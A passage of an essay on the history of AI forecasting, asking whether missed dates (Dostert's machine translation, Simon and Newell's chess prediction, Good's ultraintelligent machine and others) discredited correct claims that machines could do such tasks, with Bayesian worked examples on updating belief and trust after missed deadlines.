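# How premature timing claims discredited correct possibility claims about AI

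## Claims that something can be done and claims about when

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do tasks that people need intelligence for, such as translating, playing chess, proving theorems and diagnosing illness. Since the 1950s, its founders and promoters have told funders, colleagues and reporters that machines would do these tasks, and many of them gave dates. Many of those dates passed before machines could do the tasks, but a good part of what was promised has since come true, decades late.

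That history raises the question of whether the missed dates led people to disbelieve the founders' larger claim, that machines could do such things at all. The question has practical importance again because some researchers and advocates now hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, will probably arrive within a few years, a view known as short timelines. Like some of the founders, they could be wrong about the timing but right about what is possible. Answering the question requires separating the claim that something can be done from the claim about when, since the two are often made together.

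### One demonstration, two claims

On 7 January 1954, in New York, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed the translations. The machine had a glossary of 250 Russian words and six rules. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), explained how one rule worked. The Russian *gyeneral mayor* must be reversed to give "major general", so the linguists tagged the first word 21 and the second 110. When the machine reached a word tagged 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order.

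Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, drew two conclusions. He said that those in charge now considered it "definitely established" that machine translation "is feasible". This is a possibility claim, meaning a claim that people can in principle build a machine to do something, with no date given. He also predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machine translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. This is a timing claim, meaning a claim that something will happen by a stated date or within a stated period.

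The timing claim implies the possibility claim, because anything that will happen within five years must be possible. The possibility claim does not imply the timing claim. If no machine translates Russian by January 1959, the timing claim is false. That failure may make the possibility claim look weaker, but it does not refute it.

Dostert said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other, and he limited his forecast to certain subject areas. Such qualifications tend to get lost when a forecast is repeated. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, concluded that this very small experiment raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Those expectations were broader and firmer than Dostert's forecast.

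Dostert also made a claim about method, estimating that as many as a hundred rule-tags might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. Hand-written rules turned out not to be enough. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* (2024) how IBM itself turned in the late 1980s to statistical translation, which learns from large collections of text. So Dostert was right that a machine could translate, but wrong about when and how. An official deciding in 1960 whether to renew a translation grant was deciding whether to keep paying for a particular method.

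### From 1954 to 2026

AI became a discipline at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Soon afterwards two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Through the 1960s the main American funder was ARPA (later DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 1966 ALPAC, an official American committee, judged machine translation so harshly that its funding dried up. According to Bushell of the Royal Society, the Lighthill report did much the same to basic AI research in Britain in 1973. Funding surged in the early 1980s because of expert systems, which imitate a specialist's decisions by applying hand-written rules, and Western alarm at Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme to build intelligent computers. That boom collapsed at the end of the decade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the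 chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Researchers meanwhile moved from hand-written rules to statistics and then, after a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012, to neural networks, which learn from examples. The transformer, a network design from 2017, made possible the large language models of the present boom. By 2026 at least one public sceptic, Matthews, had recanted, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been plainly wrong in 2015 to treat worry about future AI as a distraction.

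An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and faith in it are sharply reduced. The term was already in use in 1984, when the Yale researcher Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by describing a worst case in which the big projects fail, the companies leave, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion in *The Dark Ages of AI*, a few years before much of the worst case came about.

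The standard account is that overpromising caused the AI winters. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that the pioneers made promises they could not keep, ARPA began cutting their funding, and AI lost its credibility "and with it, the ability to make promises". Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, gives a similar account of expert systems and advises today's researchers to be careful about their claims.

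Haigh rejects the first half of this account. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he argues that cuts in the 1970s hurt a few famous laboratories while the field around them grew. He measures that growth by the membership of a professional society's AI group and by how often the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in print. He also argues that nobody has shown whether the Lighthill report set off a wider collapse. He does accept that there was a winter from the late 1980s, and in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) he traces it to a bubble of hype, along with budget cuts and a failing market.

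### What would have to be true

To say that bad timing discredited a correct possibility claim, one has to show three things together:

1. The possibility claim was correct.
2. Someone attached a date to it, and the date passed unmet.
3. Credibility fell because of the miss, and not for another reason.

Dostert's possibility claim was correct. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how researchers score machine translation, reports in its subtitle that human reference translations "are no longer the best". Russian is now one of many languages that machines routinely translate. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), part of an annual comparison, ranks general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 among the ten best systems for English–Russian translation on automatic scores.

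The chess claim was correct too. The broadest claim, that a machine can match people across all intellectual work, is harder to settle. Senator, writing for a 2026 conference, says only that AGI through ever larger models cannot be ruled out. The most one can say is that the missed dates may have discredited a claim that looks far more plausible today than it did in 1975. Loosely worded possibility claims are also easier to judge correct in hindsight. "A computer can translate", for example, was arguably true on the day of the demonstration.

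A forecast can be shown to have missed its deadline only if it set one. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, gave an example on the 1984 panel. A decade earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the room, adding that fifty might not be enough. Simon and Newell, by contrast, said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future." In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that this remark has no explicit timeline. It sounds like a forecast of a few decades, but it gives no date after which it could be declared wrong.

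The hardest part is showing that the promised dates caused funders and colleagues to turn away. That depends on whether they would have turned away anyway if researchers had produced the same results and promised no dates. There are several reasons to think that some of them would have.

The methods themselves also had limits. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes some of these limits. Simple neural networks could not represent certain patterns, and search programs faced an explosion in the number of possibilities to check. The paper does not attribute the AI winters entirely to these limits. Still, an official who saw a search program fail on a realistic problem had grounds to stop funding it, even if nobody had predicted when it would succeed.

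Politics and markets also played a part. Haigh cites a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose and, for the later slump, Reagan-era budget cuts. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler attributed the 1980s winter partly to an earlier fall in American government funding and a steep drop in the price of the hardware needed to run AI programs. The price drop hurt anyone selling specialised AI machines, whatever they had promised. Upkeep was also a burden. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the most widely publicised in use, had 59 technical staff maintaining them. Even a hostile review can have other causes. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long conviction that the best research stays close to practical problems.

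Some testimony, however, supports the standard account. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who lived through the cuts of the 1970s, described colleagues "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration", in which each new proposal promised more than the last because it could not promise less. He recalled hearing that people at DARPA had decided some researchers "were going to be taught a lesson". If that is accurate, the broken promises themselves were a motive for the cuts. But this is one man's memory, published in a 1993 book, of what other people had said about two decades earlier.

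Haigh notes that enthusiasts also oversold computer graphics, databases and scientific computing in the same years, and that those fields eventually surpassed the forecasts. Overpromising alone evidently does not cause a winter. Audiences react to a gap between promise and delivery, and "they promised too much" and "the problem was harder than anyone knew" can both be fair descriptions of the same gap. The difference matters mainly to the people making the promises, who control only how much they promise.

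### Where lost credibility shows

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the AI winters as times of "disappointment, loss of confidence, and reduced funding", but these can occur separately. Lost credibility can show in reduced funding, lower professional standing, or weaker belief that AI can ever do what was claimed.

Money is the easiest of these to count and perhaps the easiest to misread, because budgets change for many reasons. Professional standing means whether other scientists treat the field as serious: whether they hire its people, give it prizes, and let it use its own name. McDermott's worst case included everybody "hurriedly" renaming their research projects, which people do when a label has become a liability but they still think the work is worth doing. Something like this did happen after the crash of the late 1980s, when companies went on writing rule-based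 software but called it "business logic". Grants also became harder to get, Haigh writes, but he has seen no evidence that AI courses vanished from universities or that established professors left in large numbers. The field did worse with prizes, since the committees for the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, chose nobody for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

Muehlhauser quotes McDermott writing in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability". If McDermott was right, some of the low standing that later writers blamed on missed dates existed before those dates arrived.

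Belief is the hardest to observe, partly because doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon is easily confused with doubt that it is possible. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because they had learned from the field's earlier optimism. This shows that they had lost confidence in the timing, but it is little evidence of whether they still thought human-level AI was possible. Funding did not fall along with that confidence. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser also cites, remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", when the promise of practical applications sustained overall funding.

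Some people kept the two beliefs apart. In a passage from 1985 reproduced in *Melanie Mitchell on AI hype*, Mitchell called the goals of AI, including programs that understand and learn, "valid but long-range". She expected slow progress and worried that the promises of people selling AI would make real advances look insignificant. Matthews also separates the two beliefs. He now gives much more weight to the people who warned early about powerful AI, but he still thinks their forecasts of 30 per cent annual economic growth are probably wrong. In 2015, he writes, he would have dismissed such a forecast outright.

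## What a missed date should do to belief in the possibility

A missed date should lower belief in the possibility, even when that belief is kept apart from belief about timing. Every deadline for a task will pass unmet if no machine can ever do it, but only some will if a machine can. So each miss is at least weak evidence of impossibility, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the revision.

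### Judging the claim

Suppose a listener gives 0.9 to the claim that a machine can in principle do some task. An advocate says that, if the task is possible, there is an 80 per cent chance that a machine will do it by a certain date, and the listener takes the advocate's word for that. The listener's probabilities are then:

- 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) that the task is possible and a machine does it on time
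- 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2) that it is possible but late
- 0.10 that it is impossible

The date passes with no machine, which rules out the 0.72. What remains adds up to 0.28, and belief in the possibility is now 0.18/0.28, about 0.64. If the advocate had said 20 per cent, "possible but late" would have had 0.72, and the miss would have lowered belief only to 0.72/0.82, about 0.88. (All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured what an official believed in 1960.)

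The calculation is quicker in odds. The listener starts at 9 to 1 in favour, and a miss multiplies those odds by the chance the advocate allowed for being late, which is 0.2 for the bold advocate and 0.8 for the cautious one. If the bold advocate sets a new date, again at 80 per cent, and misses again, belief falls to about 0.26. If the cautious advocate misses twice at 20 per cent, belief falls only to 0.85.

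How much a missed date should lower a listener's belief in the possibility depends on the chance the listener gave to the date, whatever the advocate said. If a listener heard "80 per cent" but privately thought 5 per cent, their belief would fall from 0.90 to a little under 0.90. So when Simon and Newell's ten years for chess ran out, anyone who had scoffed at the prediction learned almost nothing about what machines can do.

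An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, makes a similar point about warnings. A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, then repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg. None of these doses harms the patient, so he stops listening, and 1,000 mg kills him. The essay also compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. Under the first, there is a 2 per cent chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon each time a new type of Western weapon reaches Ukraine. Under the second, there is no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first 48.5 per cent after three new weapons and no nuclear strike. Someone who had put the chance of a strike at 98 per cent each time should quickly lose credibility.

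The essay limits this defence to things that must happen eventually and become more likely over time, and it includes powerful AI among them. But including AI assumes that the possibility claim is true. The example of the doctor will not persuade someone who doubts that AI can ever become so powerful. It relies on the fact that every drug is toxic at some dose, and whether AI has a comparable threshold is what this person is questioning.

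Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of calculation to the history of AI. He treated each year since 1956 as an attempt that might have produced AGI, and in one version he started with a 20 per cent probability that AGI was impossible. By 2020, after 64 failed years, that probability had risen to 21 per cent if the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 1,000, and to 29 per cent if it was 1 in 100. If it was 1 in 10, the probability rose to 67 per cent, which Davidson found implausibly large and took as a reason to reject such high starting odds. On the odds he preferred, six decades of failure reduce confidence that AGI is possible only a little, and reduce confidence in very short timelines more.

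A toy model by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in an editor's note to the online text of Falk, Lipson and Konold's *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), helps to show how a missed date should affect belief in the possibility of AI. In the model, a coin decides each year whether AI arrives. If it came up "AI" in 10 per cent of years, the probability of 56 years without AI would be about 0.3 per cent. If it came up "AI" in 1 per cent of years, 56 years without AI would be no surprise. The wait is therefore strong evidence against fast arrival, but it hardly helps to decide whether AI will take 200 years or two million.

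People find this reasoning hard. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four drawers are found empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67 per cent, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10 to 17 per cent. Only 12 students recognised that the first chance falls and the second rises, and none got the numbers right. Many kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty.

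An advocate who says that a missed date brings success in AI closer needs some evidence of progress besides the wait. In the desk search, the chance of finding the item in the next drawer rises after each failure because fewer drawers are left. Falk and colleagues showed that when the searcher may look in the same drawer twice, both this chance and the chance that the item is in the desk fall. In Davidson's framework, every failed year likewise lowers the chance of success in the next one.

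### Judging the speaker

An official deciding whether to renew a grant often cannot assess an argument about machine intelligence, but can check whether the people making it have been right before.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the official gives a 0.7 probability to a speaker being reliable, and that reliable speakers miss 30 per cent of their dated forecasts while unreliable ones miss 90 per cent. After one miss, the probability that the speaker is reliable falls to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.27), or about 0.44. After two, it is about 0.21. Suppose also that 90 per cent of reliable speakers' possibility claims are true, compared with 50 per cent of unreliable speakers' claims. The official's belief in the possibility then starts at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78, and falls to about 0.68 after one miss and 0.58 after two.

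In this calculation, belief in the possibility drops only because the official trusts the speaker less, not because of any evidence about the machines. The standard account of the AI winters depends on this mechanism. However many dates the speaker misses, belief never falls below 0.5, because at that point the official is ignoring the speaker.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that reliable speakers miss fewer dates than unreliable ones. In AI the difference may be small. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. If reliable speakers miss 80 per cent of their dates instead of 30, one miss lowers trust only from 0.70 to 0.67, and belief in the possibility from 0.78 to 0.77.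 An official who knows that experts and non-experts alike often get AI dates wrong should not distrust a speaker for long because of one more missed date.

The other assumption is that "reliable" is a single quality. A person can be a good judge of what machines can do and still misjudge how long it will take. If the official rates the speaker separately on each, a missed date lowers only the rating for timing. In practice, outsiders may not have the information to do this, since the date is often the only part of the claim they can check within a career.

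von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish trust that people revise by comparing a source's reports with what happened from trust that they revise by comparing the reports with their own opinions. A missed date allows the comparison with events. An undated possibility claim mostly leaves listeners to compare it with what they already think, and a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson shows where that leads. In Olsson's model, a report moves the listener's belief towards what the speaker said, and moves trust in the speaker up or down according to how well the report fits what the listener believed before.

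If a listener gives thinking machines a probability of 0.1 and trusts a speaker to be right two times in three, then by Olsson's equations, hearing the speaker say that thinking machines are possible should raise that probability to about 0.18 and lower trust in the speaker from 0.67 to about 0.55. If the listener starts at 0.9 instead, trust should rise to about 0.74. These changes in trust occur before any predicted date has passed.

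Olsson's model also lets trust fall so low that the listener takes a speaker's word as evidence for the opposite, which removes the floor at 0.5. Someone who has decided that AI promoters are usually wrong could then treat their confidence as a reason for doubt. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, when the source was fairly reliable, isolated listeners who revised their trust this way did slightly worse at finding the truth than listeners who left their trust alone. In some simulated networks, listeners who talked to one another settled into stable opposing camps.

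A forecast can also make people trust the speaker less as soon as they hear it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. People worry if it comes from a family member but suspect a scam if it comes from an acquaintance, because an unlikely message makes them doubt its source. Most funders probably found "thinking machines within ten years" unlikely. These models describe, or try to describe, consistent reasoners, and it would take experiments to find out how much trust people actually withdraw after a false alarm.

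### Arguments that depend on a method

The possibility claim has so far been treated only as a probability. But people believe it for different reasons, and a missed date is much more relevant to some of those reasons than to others.

One reason to believe AI is possible is that the brain is a physical system that does intellectual work, and it would be odd if living tissue were the only material that could. A missed deadline in 1970 does not weaken this argument, which does not include any estimate of how hard the job is and so gave no grounds for expecting success by then. For the same reason, the argument is of little use to a funder, who could accept it completely and still expect the work to take a thousand years, or doubt that people will ever be clever enough to finish it.

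Missed dates count more heavily against an argument that a particular method will scale up. Dostert's estimate of a hundred rule-tags was such an argument, and each year that more rules failed to produce good translations counted against it. Likewise, the combinatorial explosion that held up search programs was an objection to those programs, but it did not weaken the argument from the brain.

Suppose the listener's 0.9 belief that some method will work is made up of 0.6 that the current method is enough and 0.3 that the task needs another method, which nobody will have in time. Suppose also that the current method, if it is enough, has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding by the date. After a miss, belief in the current method falls from 0.6 to about 0.23, but belief that some method will work falls only from 0.9 to about 0.81. An official with these beliefs could reasonably cancel a translation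 grant and still think that computers will translate one day. Someone who saw only the cancelled grant might conclude that the official no longer thought so.

Even the founding statement of the field included a claim about method. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, quoted in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (the current edition of Davidson's report), conjectured that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. The conjecture gave no date. But a neural network can learn a skill without anyone first describing it precisely. After enough failures, a person could have given up on precise descriptions and still believed that a machine could simulate intelligence.

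*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), connects forecasts of AGI in the late 2020s and early 2030s with the view that current designs will reach it if developers keep enlarging and improving them. People who think AI needs a fundamentally new approach tend to expect AGI in the 2050s or later. If the near dates pass without AGI, belief in scaling should therefore weaken most. According to the report, the most informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike any they have encountered. Repeated failure on such tasks would count against scaling even if the forecast dates were still years away.

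A sound method can also produce a wrong date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, break a dated forecast into software, hardware and political steps, each of which has to succeed in time. They give the steps probabilities from 16 to 95 per cent, which multiply to 0.4 per cent. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, cautions against simply multiplying guesses like these, because the uncertainties may be linked. The product could be well off, but the forecast would still need every step to succeed in time. A missed date shows that at least one step failed but not which one, so an advocate can usually blame a step that leaves the favoured method intact.

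### Dates that can always move

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts, catalogued the defences that experts used when a forecast failed. One of them, according to CXO Advisory's summary of his book, was that they had merely been "off on timing". That was true of Dostert, and of Simon and Newell on chess. But someone whose prediction will never come true can use the same defence. If the advocate can always name a later date, no missed date can count against the claim.

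A single success proves a possibility claim, as Deep Blue's win did for chess, but no amount of waiting strictly refutes one. Such a claim can still be meaningful and true, but because it is hard to test, a listener is entitled to ask what else the advocate is willing to predict.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this demand of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, who were replying to critics of their own work in AI, object that the theory predicts what future superintelligent systems will do but makes no testable predictions about earlier ones, which leaves it "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have met each new piece of evidence by saying that their view was always compatible with it. They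 do not ask for a date, and if they are right, adding one would not fix the problem. The theory would need predictions about earlier systems that could turn out to be false.

The usual reply is that a forecaster can give a broad probability distribution instead of a date, and that others can score it. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2060 can be scored at each of those dates. If 2060 comes without AGI, this forecaster will have given that outcome a 20 per cent chance. If a rival gave it 90 per cent, anyone comparing the two should multiply the odds in the rival's favour by four and a half.

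Broad forecasts are less informative, though. Tetlock scored forecasters separately on calibration and discrimination, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his work. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. They discriminate well if they give probabilities near 1 to things that happen and near 0 to things that do not. A forecaster who avoids committing either way can be perfectly calibrated but discriminate badly. Someone who gives a very broad distribution over AGI dates is safe from embarrassment for decades, but for the same reason gives a funder little to act on.

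AGI can also arrive only once, and Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can yet check a forecaster's record on it because it has not arrived. They add that a good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. So the reply answers the charge of unfalsifiability in principle, but in practice forecasters have to be scored on nearer events. Davila Montenegro asks forecasters to say which observations would change their minds. Sceptics should do the same, since people can shift a forecast of "not soon" as easily as one of "soon". Sarma and colleagues offer two observations that should make people rethink long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research.

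A forecaster can move a date without evading the earlier forecast. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, which Sarma and colleagues consider a healthy response to evidence. He made the change before the earlier date had passed. The old forecast still counts, and anyone can score it alongside the new one when 2027 ends.

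## What was predicted from 1950 to 1990, and how it turned out

Nearly all the dates that AI's founders gave have passed, so anyone can check their predictions. Any check has to start from the original wording, because when Muehlhauser traced early AI predictions to their first publication, he often found that later accounts did not match the original.

### The forecasts and their hedges

The earliest prediction came from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He presented this as conjecture, and added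 that conjectures could do no harm as long as the writer distinguished them from proved facts.

Turing's forecast came true either 14 or 25 years late, depending on which test one accepts. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of the judges at a London contest, but many researchers called it a trick. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, gave interrogators five minutes with a person and a language model. Those who questioned GPT-4.5 playing a humanlike character took it for the person 73 per cent of the time.

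Simon and Newell's chess forecast was one of four that Simon read out on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The other three were that within ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about programs. Simon and Newell published the speech in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts.

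The chess forecast applied only if the rules allowed computers to compete. Simon also warned his audience that successful programs of the kind he had in mind were "still very few". He could point to one that told the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a theorem-prover that he and Newell had written with a colleague.

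The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal. Garvey recounts that Bellman called the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society's intellectual leaders to developments they judged "only a decade off". So they used the date to get people to act, which claiming only that the developments were possible would have been less likely to do.

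*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reports that Simon told an interviewer in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. He was right about the factor, since Deep Blue won forty years after the speech, but he judged his other predictions too favourably. In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the proof. The first good candidate for the theorem he predicted came two years after the interview, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Nobody specified which critics had to agree that a computer's music had value, and most theories in psychology have never taken the form of programs.

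Simon went further in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that people would be technically able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". He also wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving powers within a decade. The essay is also the source of his most quoted forecast, that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Later writers often date this forecast to 1965, when a book reprinted it, which moves its deadline from 1980 to 1985.

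Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people will keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. In Simon's own example, which Langlois quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, although the machines are faster than both. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do. A better reason for doubt is his remark that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which is hard to reconcile with "any work".

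Langlois thinks the economic half of Simon's essay, which few people quote, has held up very well. Simon expected people to move from routine work into maintenance, design, management and personal service, and by 2002 many had.

The mathematician I. J. Good made the forecast closest to present concerns. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was partly answering a scientist who had said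 on television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man, since it is easier to make brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build that machine, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent.

This reasoning contains no dates, but Good gave some separately, and Muehlhauser lists them. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if it came within the next hundred years. In 1962 his guess for the explosion was 1978. In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away, compared with the 20 years he had guessed in 1959.

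Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century was modest. Someone who was 90 per cent confident that such a machine was possible, and who read Good's phrase as 60 per cent, should still have been about 78 per cent confident after the century ended without one. Good was more careless about hardware, writing that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses a second by 1980. Processors reached that speed around 2000. He was much more accurate about method. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", run a great many operations in parallel, learn from reward and punishment as a child does, and be fluent in ordinary language. That description is closer to the systems of the 2020s than to anything his contemporaries were running.

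Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he had dropped the "may" and was "convinced" that within a generation, whose length he did not specify, few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved".

Minsky denied making the boldest forecast attributed to him. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years", which would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky said the quotation was made up and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe him. Bert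 Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said Darrach described watching it hurry from office to office, although the team were changing computers during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Historians should not attribute the quotation to Minsky without warning that he may not have said it. Life's readers had no such warning, so as far as they knew, a leader of the field had promised a thinking machine by 1978. If the missed date reduced AI's credibility with them, it would have done so whether or not Minsky said the words.

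In 1988, Hans Moravec was confident that exponential growth would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, according to a quotation in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts. The quotation is second-hand, and its exact wording matters. Muehlhauser says Moravec made his forecasts by extending the trend in computer power to the point where it matched an estimate of the brain's. The Archive concludes that the hardware arrived on schedule without the abilities. Even a correct forecast of when computers would match the brain's power could not show when people would know how to program them.

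| Forecast | Date given | Position in late 2026 | Error | Possibility claim | Timing claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: a computer fools interrogators in 30 per cent of five-minute games | About 2000 | Done in 2014 (disputed) or 2025 | 14 or 25 years | Held | Failed |
| Simon and Newell: world chess champion | 1967 | Done in 1997 | 30 years | Held | Failed |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Done, in 1996 at the earliest | 29 years or more | Held | Failed |
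| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test | Unclear | Probably held | Unclear |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Has not happened | 59 years so far | Not a claim about what machines can do | Failed |
| Simon (1960): the brain's problem-solving powers | 1970 | Done in large part | More than 50 years | Largely held | Failed |
| Simon (1960): any work that a man can do | 1980 | Not done, least of all manual work | 46 years so far | Open | Failed |
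| Good: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Not built | 26 years so far | Open | Failed, but he allowed for a miss |
| Minsky (1967): AI "substantially solved" | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years | Arguable | About 30 years | Largely held | Failed |
| Minsky in Darrach (disputed): average human general intelligence | 1978 | Not done in full, since the machine was also to grease cars | 48 years so far | Open | Failed, if he said it |
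| Moravec (1988): humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Arguable for intellectual work, not for physical work | 16 years so far | Open | Failed |

No forecast in the table clearly met its date. The forecasts about single, checkable tasks came true 14 to 30 years late, and most of those about general ability remain open or arguable. Turing's error was small relative to the fifty years he allowed, while Simon and Newell's chess forecast took four times as long as they said to come true. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Simon and Newell's forecast would have looked much better if they had allowed fifty years, as Turing did.

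### The sceptics on the same terms

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against the founders. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He argued that a good chess player sees at a glance which part of the board matters, while a program has to count out moves one by one. People likewise use their situation to understand an ambiguous sentence, without running through every reading. Dreyfus traced these abilities to a background of skill and bodily experience that nobody could write out as rules and facts, which were all that the programs of the day could use.

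Dreyfus often stated his conclusion more broadly, as a limit on what a "digital computer" can do. Muehlhauser, who expected to agree with the critics of the 1965 report before he read it, points out that Dreyfus elsewhere makes clear he means a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Langlois interprets Dreyfus as claiming in his later work that computers will never do what human brains can.

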